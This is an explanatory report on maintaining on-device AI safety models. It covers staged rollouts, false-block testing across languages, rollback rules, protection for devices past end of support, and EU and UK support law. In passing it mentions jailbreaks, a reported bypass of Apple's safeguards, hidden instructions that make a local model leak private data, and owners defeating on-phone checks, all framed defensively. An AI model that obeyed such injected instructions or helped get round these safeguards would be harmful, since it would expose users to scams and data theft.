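Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). The stages can still be short. Microsoft's own Defender software has a setting that gives companies three hours to notice a false alarm before new signatures reach their main computers. For changes to Defender's engine, Microsoft recommends a two-day delay.

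### Testing for missed attacks and false blocks

The maker should test the compressed file for false blocks as well as missed attacks, and do so in every language.

In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) compared Meta's compact safety model with the larger model it replaced. They had made the compact model by removing some layers, storing the weights in 4 bits and retraining the result to imitate an 8-billion-parameter model. The false-block rate in the table is the share of harmless test items that each model flagged.

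| Language | False-block rate, larger model | False-block rate, compact model | F1, larger model | F1, compact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.0% | 8.4% | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| French | 1.2% | 7.2% | 93.9 | 87.3 |
| German | 6.0% | 13.5% | 85.1 | 84.7 |
| Italian | 11.1% | 11.1% | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Spanish | 8.4% | 8.4% | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Portuguese | 10.8% | 11.2% | 79.8 | 84.4 |
| Hindi | 8.8% | 10.4% | 81.5 | 78.2 |
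| Vietnamese | 9.9% | 13.0% | 81.9 | 82.5 |
| Indonesian | 8.3% | 12.1% | 87.5 | 83.3 |

In six of the eight languages other than English, the compact model blocked more harmless items than the larger one. A maker that tested only in English would have missed this and concluded that the compact model was better in every way. F1 scores alone would not have revealed the problem either, since F1 barely changed in German while false blocks more than doubled, and both rose in Vietnamese. The paper says the compact model matched or beat the larger one's F1 in five of those eight languages, but its own figures show this for only four.

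These rates come from a test set that Meta built around categories of harm, so everyday messages would probably produce far fewer false blocks.

Compression can also weaken the main model's refusals. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) proposes a separate filter for compressed language models, but warns that the filter may misjudge unfamiliar prompts because it is not trained continuously. The maker should therefore test the compressed main model and the filter both separately and together.

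The most efficient way to compare the old and new versions is to run both on the same harmless texts and count only the disagreements. Suppose that of 20,000 texts, the new version alone blocks 30 and the old version alone blocks 10. If the two were equally strict, the 40 disagreements would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of √40/2 ≈ 3.2. Thirty is more than three standard deviations above the expected 20, so the new version is almost certainly stricter. Reading the 30 texts will often show why.

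Small test sets can be falsely reassuring. If a model blocks none of 1,000 harmless texts in one language, its true false-block rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, someone who sends 50 harmless texts a day would have one blocked about once a week.

Makers also update filters to make them less strict. In its notes for version 26.4, Apple promises fewer blocks of harmless content, and the same release fixed the bypass that RSAC had reported. Apple appears to have loosened its safeguard in one respect and tightened it in another. An app developer who had relied on the older filter to stop borderline requests would need to repeat the attack tests as well as the tests for false blocks.

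Adapters, prompts and thresholds made for an old model may not suit a new one, so each of these files should list the model versions its maker has tested it with. If an app finds no file that matches the installed model, it should switch off the feature or use a stricter general filter instead of quietly running without that safety layer.

Apple recommends giving prompts version numbers and keeping a record of changes. Developers who store their prompts on a server can switch back to an earlier version.

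### A staged rollout in numbers

Suppose a million phones run a safety model that checks 50 texts a day on each phone. The old version wrongly blocks one text in a thousand. A new version fixes a weakness that scammers are using, and the maker releases it to 1%, then 10%, 50% and 100% of the phones, chosen at random. For simplicity, assume every phone installs the new version on the day the maker offers it.

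Each phone sends the maker two numbers a day, the texts checked and the texts blocked. The maker compares the phones that have the new version with those that do not. The smallest increase in the false-block rate that it can reliably detect is about:

*d* = 2.8 × √(10 × *p* × (1/*T*₁ + 1/*T*₀))

Here *p* is the old false-block rate, *T*₁ is the number of texts the new version checked, and *T*₀ is the number the old one checked. The factor 2.8 gives the maker an 80% chance of detecting an increase of this size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The factor 10 is an assumption that allows for uneven use, since a nurse who writes about overdoses may see many false blocks while most people see none.

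| Stage | Phones with the new version | Increase detectable in one day, all users | Same, in a language with 1% of users | Exposed device-days added by each extra day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.040 points | 0.40 points | 990,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.013 points | 0.13 points | 900,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.008 points | 0.08 points | 500,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | No phones left to compare | No phones left to compare | 0 |

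The first stage is good at catching large faults. If the new version blocked 1% of harmless texts, the maker would see the problem on the first day, after about 4,500 extra false blocks. A release to everyone would have caused about 450,000.

The first stage protects small language groups much less. Their false-block rate could rise by just under 0.40 percentage points and easily go unnoticed, although those users would go from one false block every 20 days to about one every four. The maker can reduce this risk by including more of their phones in the first stage. If it checks 20 languages separately, it should also require stronger evidence for each one, because a 5% false-alarm rate per language would produce an average of one false alarm per stage.

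Delaying an update is expensive when attackers are already using the weakness. In the earlier scam example, each exposed device-day cost about $0.07 (one attempt per 1,000 days × a 35-percentage-point difference in success × $200). Spending one day at each of the first three stages adds 2.39 million exposed device-days, or about $167,000 in losses, while spending a week at each adds 16.7 million, or about $1.2 million.

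Widening the rollout also reveals small faults sooner than waiting does. A full week at 1% could at best detect an increase of 0.015 points and would add 6.9 million exposed device-days. One day at 1% followed by one at 10% could detect an increase of 0.013 points and would add only 1.9 million, but 100,000 phones would have the new version instead of 10,000. For an urgent fix, a day at each stage is reasonable because it covers both daytime use and overnight charging. A routine update can take a week per stage, which gives slower faults such as memory leaks time to appear.

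Real rollouts are slower because phones do not all install an update on the first day. With an adoption half-life of 11 days, only about 1,200 of the first 10,000 phones would have the new version after two days. The maker should decide when to widen the release based on how many texts the new version has checked, rather than the number of days since release. Phones that update quickly may also belong to unusual users, so it helps to compare each phone with its own record from the week before.

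The maker can't tell false blocks from correct ones by the counts alone. In this example, the newly caught scams would raise the block rate by only 0.0007 points, so any increase large enough to detect would come mostly from other messages. If a new version is supposed to catch much more harmful content, the maker needs another signal, such as how often people choose to view a message after a warning.

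### When to return to an older version

If a rollout reveals a fault, the quickest remedy is often to restore the old version. On Android, Google's AICore keeps the old copy of Gemini Nano for up to three days so that a phone can return to it at once, without downloading gigabytes again, according to 9to5Google's *Google explains why Android AICore occasionally takes up more storage*.

Going back to an older version in this way is generally against security practice. An attacker who gains temporary control of a phone could install an older version of Android with a known hole and use it to take permanent control. The Android Open Source Project explains that phones prevent this by recording, in tamper-evident storage, the newest version they have run and not starting anything older. With a safety model, the person who wants the old version may be the phone's owner rather than an attacker.

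The two practices can work together if the device raises its minimum version only after the new copy has passed its health check. The right response then depends on the situation:

| Situation | Return to the old version? |
|---|---|
| The new copy fails its health check | Yes, automatically, even if the old version has a known hole |
| The new copy runs but has a fault, and the old version has no known hole | Yes, on the maker's signed order |
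| The new copy runs but has a fault, and the old version has a known hole | Only if the fault does more harm than the hole |
| The owner or an app asks for the old version | No |

Returning a device to the old version automatically after a failed health check adds little risk, because the device was running that version a few minutes earlier. But someone could make the check fail on purpose, for example by filling the phone's memory, so the device should try the update again later, and the maker should count how many devices keep returning to the old version.

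A signed order can return devices to earlier weights without breaking the rule against older versions. If version 5 is faulty, the maker can publish a version 6 with the same weights as version 4. The version number still goes up, and a device that has kept the old file can match its hash and skip the download. The order must also restore the thresholds, adapters and prompts that belong with those weights.

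The device should delete the spare copy when the fallback period ends. A three-day period is reasonable for an ordinary update, but a few hours would be safer for one that fixes a flaw attackers are exploiting.

Attackers can also exploit a minimum version to block updates. In what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack, someone with a stolen signing key raises the version number far above the real one, so devices reject every later update as an old version. The maker therefore needs a way to replace the stolen key and reset the number.

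The third situation in the table requires estimating both harms. In the scam example, the hole costs 7 cents per phone per day. Suppose each false block costs the user 50 cents in lost time, an invented figure. At 50 texts a day, the two costs are equal when the new version raises the false-block rate by 0.28 percentage points. An increase from 0.1% to 0.2% would cost 2.5 cents a day, so the maker should keep the new version and repair it. An increase from 0.1% to 1% would cost about 22 cents a day, so the maker should return to the old one.

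If a stopgap rule such as a blocklist stops 60% of the scams on the old version, the hole costs only 2.8 cents per phone per day, and returning to that version becomes the better choice once the increase exceeds about 0.11 points. The maker should prepare and test such a rule before the rollout begins, so it can send the rule out with the old weights.

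## Protecting devices that will not get the update

Some devices will keep an old safeguard no matter how well its maker builds and releases the new one. In the firmware example, these devices accounted for about 76 of the 99 exposed days per phone. The maker can still protect many of them, but the right measure depends on why the fix doesn't reach them.

### Five reasons a fix does not arrive

| Cause | How it shows in the maker's log | What can still reach the device |
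|---|---|---|
| The maker has ended support | An old phone model or system version | App updates and small rule files, while the app still supports that system |
| Too little memory or too old a chip | The device never becomes eligible for the new model | Rules, or a smaller model |
| Long offline | No reports for weeks | Nothing until it reconnects |
| Updates switched off | Daily reports, but the fix stays uninstalled | Files that the app fetches for itself, and a request to the owner |
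| The owner wants the old version | The same as the row above, or a false version number | Only checks that run somewhere else |

The maker cannot tell from a log whether someone left the fix uninstalled to save mobile data or to protect a jailbreak. It can offer a smaller download over Wi-Fi and see who accepts, but those who still refuse will include people from both groups, so it would be wrong to treat them all as attackers.

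An offline phone can't receive a scam message, though its owner can still ask the local model for anything. For most owners, the risk comes just after the phone reconnects, when weeks of messages arrive at once but the update is delayed until the phone charges overnight. An app can reduce this risk by fetching its small rule files before it opens the messages.

### Phones and headsets past the end of support

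End of support is the date after which a maker ships no more updates for a device. Samsung's Galaxy S21, S21 Plus and S21 Ultra have reached it, according to Jungco. Some protection can continue after that date. Google still sends new malware signatures to phones running versions as old as Android 7 through Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner. A safety model inside an app can also keep working after system support ends if the developer keeps the app compatible with old versions of Android.

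Meta promises security updates for its headsets and glasses for at least five years after a device first goes on sale in the United States.

| Device | Security updates until at least | Time left in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quest 2 and Quest Pro | December 2027 | 12 months |
| Quest 3 | 10 October 2028 | 22 months |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses, first generation | 17 October 2028 | 22 months |
| Quest 3S | 15 October 2029 | 34 months |
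| Ray-Ban Meta glasses, second generation | 17 September 2030 | 45 months |

The update period starts when a model first goes on sale, so late buyers get less of it. Someone who buys a Quest 3 in December 2026 can count on less than two years of updates, although Meta may extend the period.

The original Quest, which Meta launched in May 2019, is no longer on the list. Its support ended in steps:

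- **October 2020:** Meta stopped selling it.
- **February 2023:** It received its last new system version, v50.
- **March 2023:** Its owners lost access to Horizon Home, Meta's virtual living room, according to TweakTown's *Meta is ending support for the original Oculus Quest VR headset*. Meta also stopped them from creating or joining parties, its group voice calls (KitGuru's *The Meta Quest 1 will no longer receive any major updates*).
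- **31 August 2024:** Meta ended bug fixes and security updates.
- **Early 2025:** Meta's store began to block any app update that included support for the headset, as UploadVR's *Developers Can No Longer Support Quest 1 In Store App Updates* reports.

People who bought the headset in its last month on sale got less than four years of security updates. They can still use it and install older versions of apps. Meta offered no trade-in, and its cheapest new headset cost $300 when the store stopped accepting updates for the old one.

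The last step mattered most for a safety model inside an app, because a developer who repaired the model after that could no longer deliver it to these headsets as an app update. An app that already fetched its model or rules from the developer's own server could presumably still do so. Developers therefore need to add server delivery while the store still accepts their updates.

The statement of compliance that must accompany each Apple Vision Pro sold in Britain includes the minimum support period. Being able to install the latest visionOS shows only that Apple still supports the headset for now.

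### Phones that cannot run the new model

A model has to fit in memory alongside everything else the phone is running. At half a byte per weight, a model with 4 billion weights takes up about 2 GB. That is a sixth of the memory in a 12 GB phone but half in a 4 GB one.

The newest Gemini Nano, nano-v4, runs on only seven phones in Google's November 2026 list, all released that year. Android Developers Blog (2026) reported in April that more than 140 million devices had any version of Gemini Nano. That is about one Android device in twenty, if the billion phones without security updates make up 40% of the total.

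Google requires 12 GB of memory for Gemini Intelligence, though many people quote that figure as a requirement for nano-v4. Gemini Intelligence is a set of features that includes an assistant able to carry out tasks in more than 40 apps. Li's *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* reproduces Google's conditions. A phone needs at least 12 GB of memory, an approved flagship chip and nano-v3 or later, and its maker must provide five Android upgrades and six years of security updates. Thurrott's *Google Details Strict Hardware Requirements for Gemini Intelligence on Android* notes that Apple requires only 8 GB for its own AI features.

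*Gemini Nano 4* (2026), a June blog post by the software company NineTwoThree, applied these conditions to nano-v4. It expected the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 to get the model and ruled out the Pixel 9 because that phone had nano-v2. By November, Google still listed the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 under nano-v3 and had moved the Pixel 9 up to nano-v3 as well.

The Pixel 9's move to a newer model shows that a phone may lack the newest model because its maker hasn't decided to provide it, even if the hardware can run it. An app should therefore check which version of the model is on the phone each time the app starts. A developer who had permanently excluded the Pixel 9 by name would now be excluding phones that have a newer model.

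### Remedies and how they work

An app can disable a risky feature on phones running a version below a set minimum. The developer keeps a small signed file on a server that lists the lowest acceptable version for each feature. When the app starts, it fetches the file, compares it with the version on the phone and switches off any feature whose minimum is not met.

Requiring at least nano-v3 would exclude 27 of the 73 device models in Google's list, and requiring at least nano-v4 would exclude 66. A developer should raise the minimum only when a test shows that the older version has the weakness. The app also needs a rule for phones that report no version, because blocking them all might shut out every Galaxy S25.

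When a phone can't run the current safety model, a server can run it instead if the phone is online. This reduces the user's privacy, as antivirus lookups do, so the app should ask first. The method is strongest when the risky action already needs a server. If an assistant places orders through a shop, for example, the shop's server can run its own check before accepting an order, and nothing the owner does to the phone will change the result. Another person's phone can also provide protection, since a recipient's nudity check still works when the sender has disabled theirs.

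A developer can give each safety model an expiry date, after which the features that depend on it stop working until the device updates. Unlike a minimum version requirement, an expiry date works on a phone that never contacts the developer.

A model's expiry date has to leave enough time for ordinary update delays. Suppose a maker releases a model every 180 days and the adoption half-life is 11 days. After 73 days (11 × log₂ 100), 99% of the devices that update will have the new model. If each model expires 253 days (180 + 73) after its release, only about 1% of those devices will still have the old one when it expires. When no new model is ready, the maker can send a small signed file that extends the date. But if the maker goes out of business, the feature will stop on every device once the date passes.

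Expiry suits a feature that creates a risk, such as a language model that can act on messages, but not a check that protects the owner. If a nudity filter stopped working on its expiry date, a child would go from slightly outdated protection to none.

**Developers can ship a smaller fix for old hardware.** Where small rule files are not enough, a compact safety model can cover more, but developers must test and maintain another version. Using Gemini Nano to judge messages is a poor substitute because Google allows apps to use it only while they are open on the screen, so it could not screen a message that arrived while the app was closed. Requests also fail once an app has used up its quota.

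Developers can reduce the harm from an attack on a phone that will not get the update by limiting what the local model may do. AgentRunner, a Google developer tool, lets Gemini Nano call an app's functions in several steps. Google supports it on all three versions of the model, so a developer can give the oldest supported version the same powers as the newest. But the developer chooses which functions to offer, and on a nano-v2 phone the app could let the model read a message and draft a reply while leaving out the functions for sending the reply or making payments. A successful attack would then produce a bad draft that the owner still has to approve.

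Makers should tell users when their device will not get an update. In its last notice to owners of the original Quest, Meta gave the date security patches would end and warned that private data on the headset "would be at risk of compromise" if someone found a new flaw (reproduced in Road to VR's *Meta is Pulling the Plug on Quest 1 Security Patches Next Month*, 2024). A notice about a safeguard should also name the feature and the steps that would help, such as freeing storage, but should not describe the attack. On a child's phone, the maker has to allow for an abusive adult reading the notice.

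The remedies differ in how much they burden people with old or cheap devices and in how hard they are for an owner to bypass.

| Remedy | Cost to people with old or cheap devices | Can a determined owner defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum version | They lose the feature, possibly until they buy another phone | Yes, by altering the app or what the phone reports |
| Server check | Mobile data, delay and less privacy; no help offline | Not if the server also controls the action; otherwise yes |
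| Expiry | They lose the feature on a fixed date, even if they did nothing wrong | Yes, by changing the clock or the app, though a secure time source makes it harder |
| Smaller fix | Weaker protection and perhaps more false blocks | Yes, by blocking the download |
| Fewer permissions | More steps to do by hand | Yes, on a modified phone, but an outsider cannot |
| Notice | Worry, and pressure to spend money | It does not try to stop the owner |

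Nearly every remedy that runs on the phone fails against an owner with enough skill and patience. Most remain useful against outsiders, who can't alter the victim's app. They also stop owners who would copy someone else's jailbreak but wouldn't modify their phones.

### Switch the feature off, or leave a weak safeguard running?

Switching off is most justified when attackers know about the weakness and a single successful attack does lasting damage. Most owners can't judge the risk, and a safeguard that appears to work may make them less careful. A maker that leaves a known weakness in place is choosing to let some owners get hurt.

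However, an old safeguard can still stop most familiar attacks, as Piet and colleagues found with a detector they left unchanged. People who lose a feature because its safeguard is out of date may move to an app with no safeguard or download an open model. The loss also falls mainly on people who can't afford a new phone. Some of them may depend on the feature, as a blind person might depend on a model that describes pictures.

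Makers can resolve much of the disagreement by treating a feature separately from the safety check on it. A scam warning or a nudity filter is itself the protection, so switching it off because it misses some attacks also exposes the owner to the ones it still catches. The maker should keep it running and tell the owner that it is out of date, unless it wrongly blocks so much that the owner would be better off without it.

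When a feature creates the risk, reducing its permissions can be better than leaving it unchanged or disabling it. Suppose an assistant reads incoming messages, and each phone receives one malicious message every 1,000 days. The attack works 40% of the time on phones with the old safeguard. These figures are invented.

| What the assistant may do on these phones | Loss per successful attack | Expected loss per day | Value to the owner per day | Balance |
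|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, draft, send and buy | $200 | 8 cents | 5 cents | −3 cents |
| Read and draft only | $5 | 0.2 cents | 3 cents | +2.8 cents |
| Nothing | $0 | 0 cents | 0 cents | 0 cents |

The middle option removes almost all of the danger and lets owners keep more than half of the assistant's value. If the maker considered only the first and last rows, it would switch the assistant off.

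This calculation assumes that the person who benefits also bears the loss. When a local model helps its owner harm somebody else, the owner's convenience should count for much less. Switching the feature off is then easier to justify but less likely to work, because these owners have a reason to bypass the shutoff.

### What EU and UK law requires in December 2026

Three sets of rules govern how long makers must support phones and similar devices. They were written for ordinary software, so applying them to a safety model takes some interpretation.

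| | EU ecodesign rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act | UK product security regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 20 June 2025 | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties | 29 April 2024 |
| Covers headsets and smart glasses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum support | Five years after the maker stops placing the model on the market, with a condition | Five years, or the expected time in use if that is shorter | None, but the maker must publish a period |

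The ecodesign rules for phones and tablets are in Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1670. As adopted in 2023, it requires makers to offer free operating system updates to every unit of a model during the five years. Security updates must arrive within four months of the release of the underlying update. However, the duty applies to makers "if they provide" such updates, so a maker could argue that it need not produce any.

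The duty applies to the operating system. It would cover updates to Apple's local model and filters, which come with the system, but not updates to a safety model inside an ordinary app. It is less clear whether SafetyCore and AICore are covered, because Google updates them separately. Whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability makes little difference, because these rules govern how makers pass on updates and don't require them to fix any particular flaw.

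From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers to repair vulnerabilities without delay and free of charge during the support period. They must turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate, and ship security fixes separately from new features where they can. They must also tell buyers at the time of purchase which month and year support ends. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

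These duties apply to a product that reached the market before 11 December 2027 only if the maker substantially modifies it later, so most phones now in use will never benefit. Owners also keep the right to switch off automatic updates, so the Act does not prevent people from keeping an old version.

Another provision lets a maker stop repairing earlier versions of a software product once it has released a substantially modified one, but only if users of the earlier versions can move to the newest version free and without paying to change their hardware. If version 5 of an app needs a 12 GB phone, its developer would apparently have to keep repairing version 4 for people whose phones have less.

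It may not matter whether a safety model counts as software under the Act. The Act defines software as the part of a system "which consists of computer code", and a model's weights are numbers. But the Act regulates the whole product, and it defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of that product which a cyber threat can exploit. A phone or app with a defective safety model can have such a flaw whether or not the weights are code. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, mentions adversarial attacks as an AI-specific vulnerability, though only for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Garberding (2026) treats AI systems as products under the Act and asks how weights should appear in the list of software components that the Act requires.

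Whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability depends on the kind of attack. The table applies the text's definitions to four cases. Its classifications are interpretations, not official positions.

| Bypass | A vulnerability? | Must the maker report attacks that use it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the local model reveal private data | Very probably | Yes |
| Scammers find a wording that the scam detector always misses | Arguable | Only if it is a vulnerability |
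| A stranger's nude picture gets past the filter | Doubtful, since harmful content is not clearly a cyber threat | Probably not |
| An adult jailbreaks the model on their own phone | Possibly | No |

The scam detector is the hardest case in deciding whether a model's misses count as vulnerabilities under the Act. Scammers would be exploiting a predictable weakness to harm users. But every safety model misses something, and the Act forbids makers to sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, so if every miss counted, nobody could sell one. A sensible rule would count a repeatable method of defeating the model, but not a single wrong verdict.

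The last row follows from the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it "without permission of the system owner". An adult who jailbreaks their own phone has given permission. It is less clear whether the definition covers a teenager who jailbreaks a phone that a parent owns.

The reporting duty already applies. A maker that becomes aware of active exploitation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also inform affected users. The duty covers products sold before the Act applied. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the Commission's guidance confirms that the duty continues after support ends. Meta would therefore have to report any attack it learned of on the original Quest,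 but would not have to repair the headset.

The duty to report depends on what the maker knows, and makers of local safeguards know little about attacks on them. Apple would probably not have had to report the bypass that RSAC found in its safeguards, because the researchers were acting in good faith and had no evidence that attackers had used it. From December 2027, however, the Act will require makers to publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix in the products it covers. They may delay this only until users have had a chance to install the fix. If such a bypass counts as a vulnerability, a silent fix like Apple's would no longer be allowed.

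The European Commission published its Cyber Resilience Act guidance on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to refer to it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Under the guidance, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a substantial modification does not automatically restart the support period, but the maker must reassess that period. The Act will still apply in full from 11 December 2027, according to the timetable in the Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

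The UK regime is mainly about disclosure. Under *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), a maker must publish the minimum period for which it will provide security updates and may not shorten it afterwards, but the rules don't set how long that period must be. Makers declare their own compliance, and no outside body has to test the product, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*.

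On a phone, the published period covers software that comes pre-installed or that the phone needs for its intended purposes. It would cover a built-in safety model if repairing the model counts as a security update, which the text defines as one that "protects or enhances the security of a product". It would not cover a safety model in an optional app. For headsets and glasses, the rules also cover the maker's own companion software, such as the phone app for Meta's glasses.

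The text doesn't define "vulnerability". Makers must provide a contact for reports of security issues and say when the sender will hear back, but these rules don't require them to fix what people report. A researcher could report a bypassed filter, and the maker could reply that it doesn't consider the bypass a security issue.

Later amendments have changed little for phones and headsets. According to the government's guidance page, *Regulations*, certain vehicles have been exempt since February 2025. Under the current text, some Japanese and Singaporean security labels also count as proof of compliance. According to the same page, the regime excludes tablets without a mobile connection unless they are designed exclusively for children under 14, so it does not cover an ordinary Wi-Fi tablet that a family gives to a child.

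These rules require a maker to support a phone only for the period it chose to publish, so Britain's planned nudity block for children's devices could not rely on them to reach phones whose support has ended.
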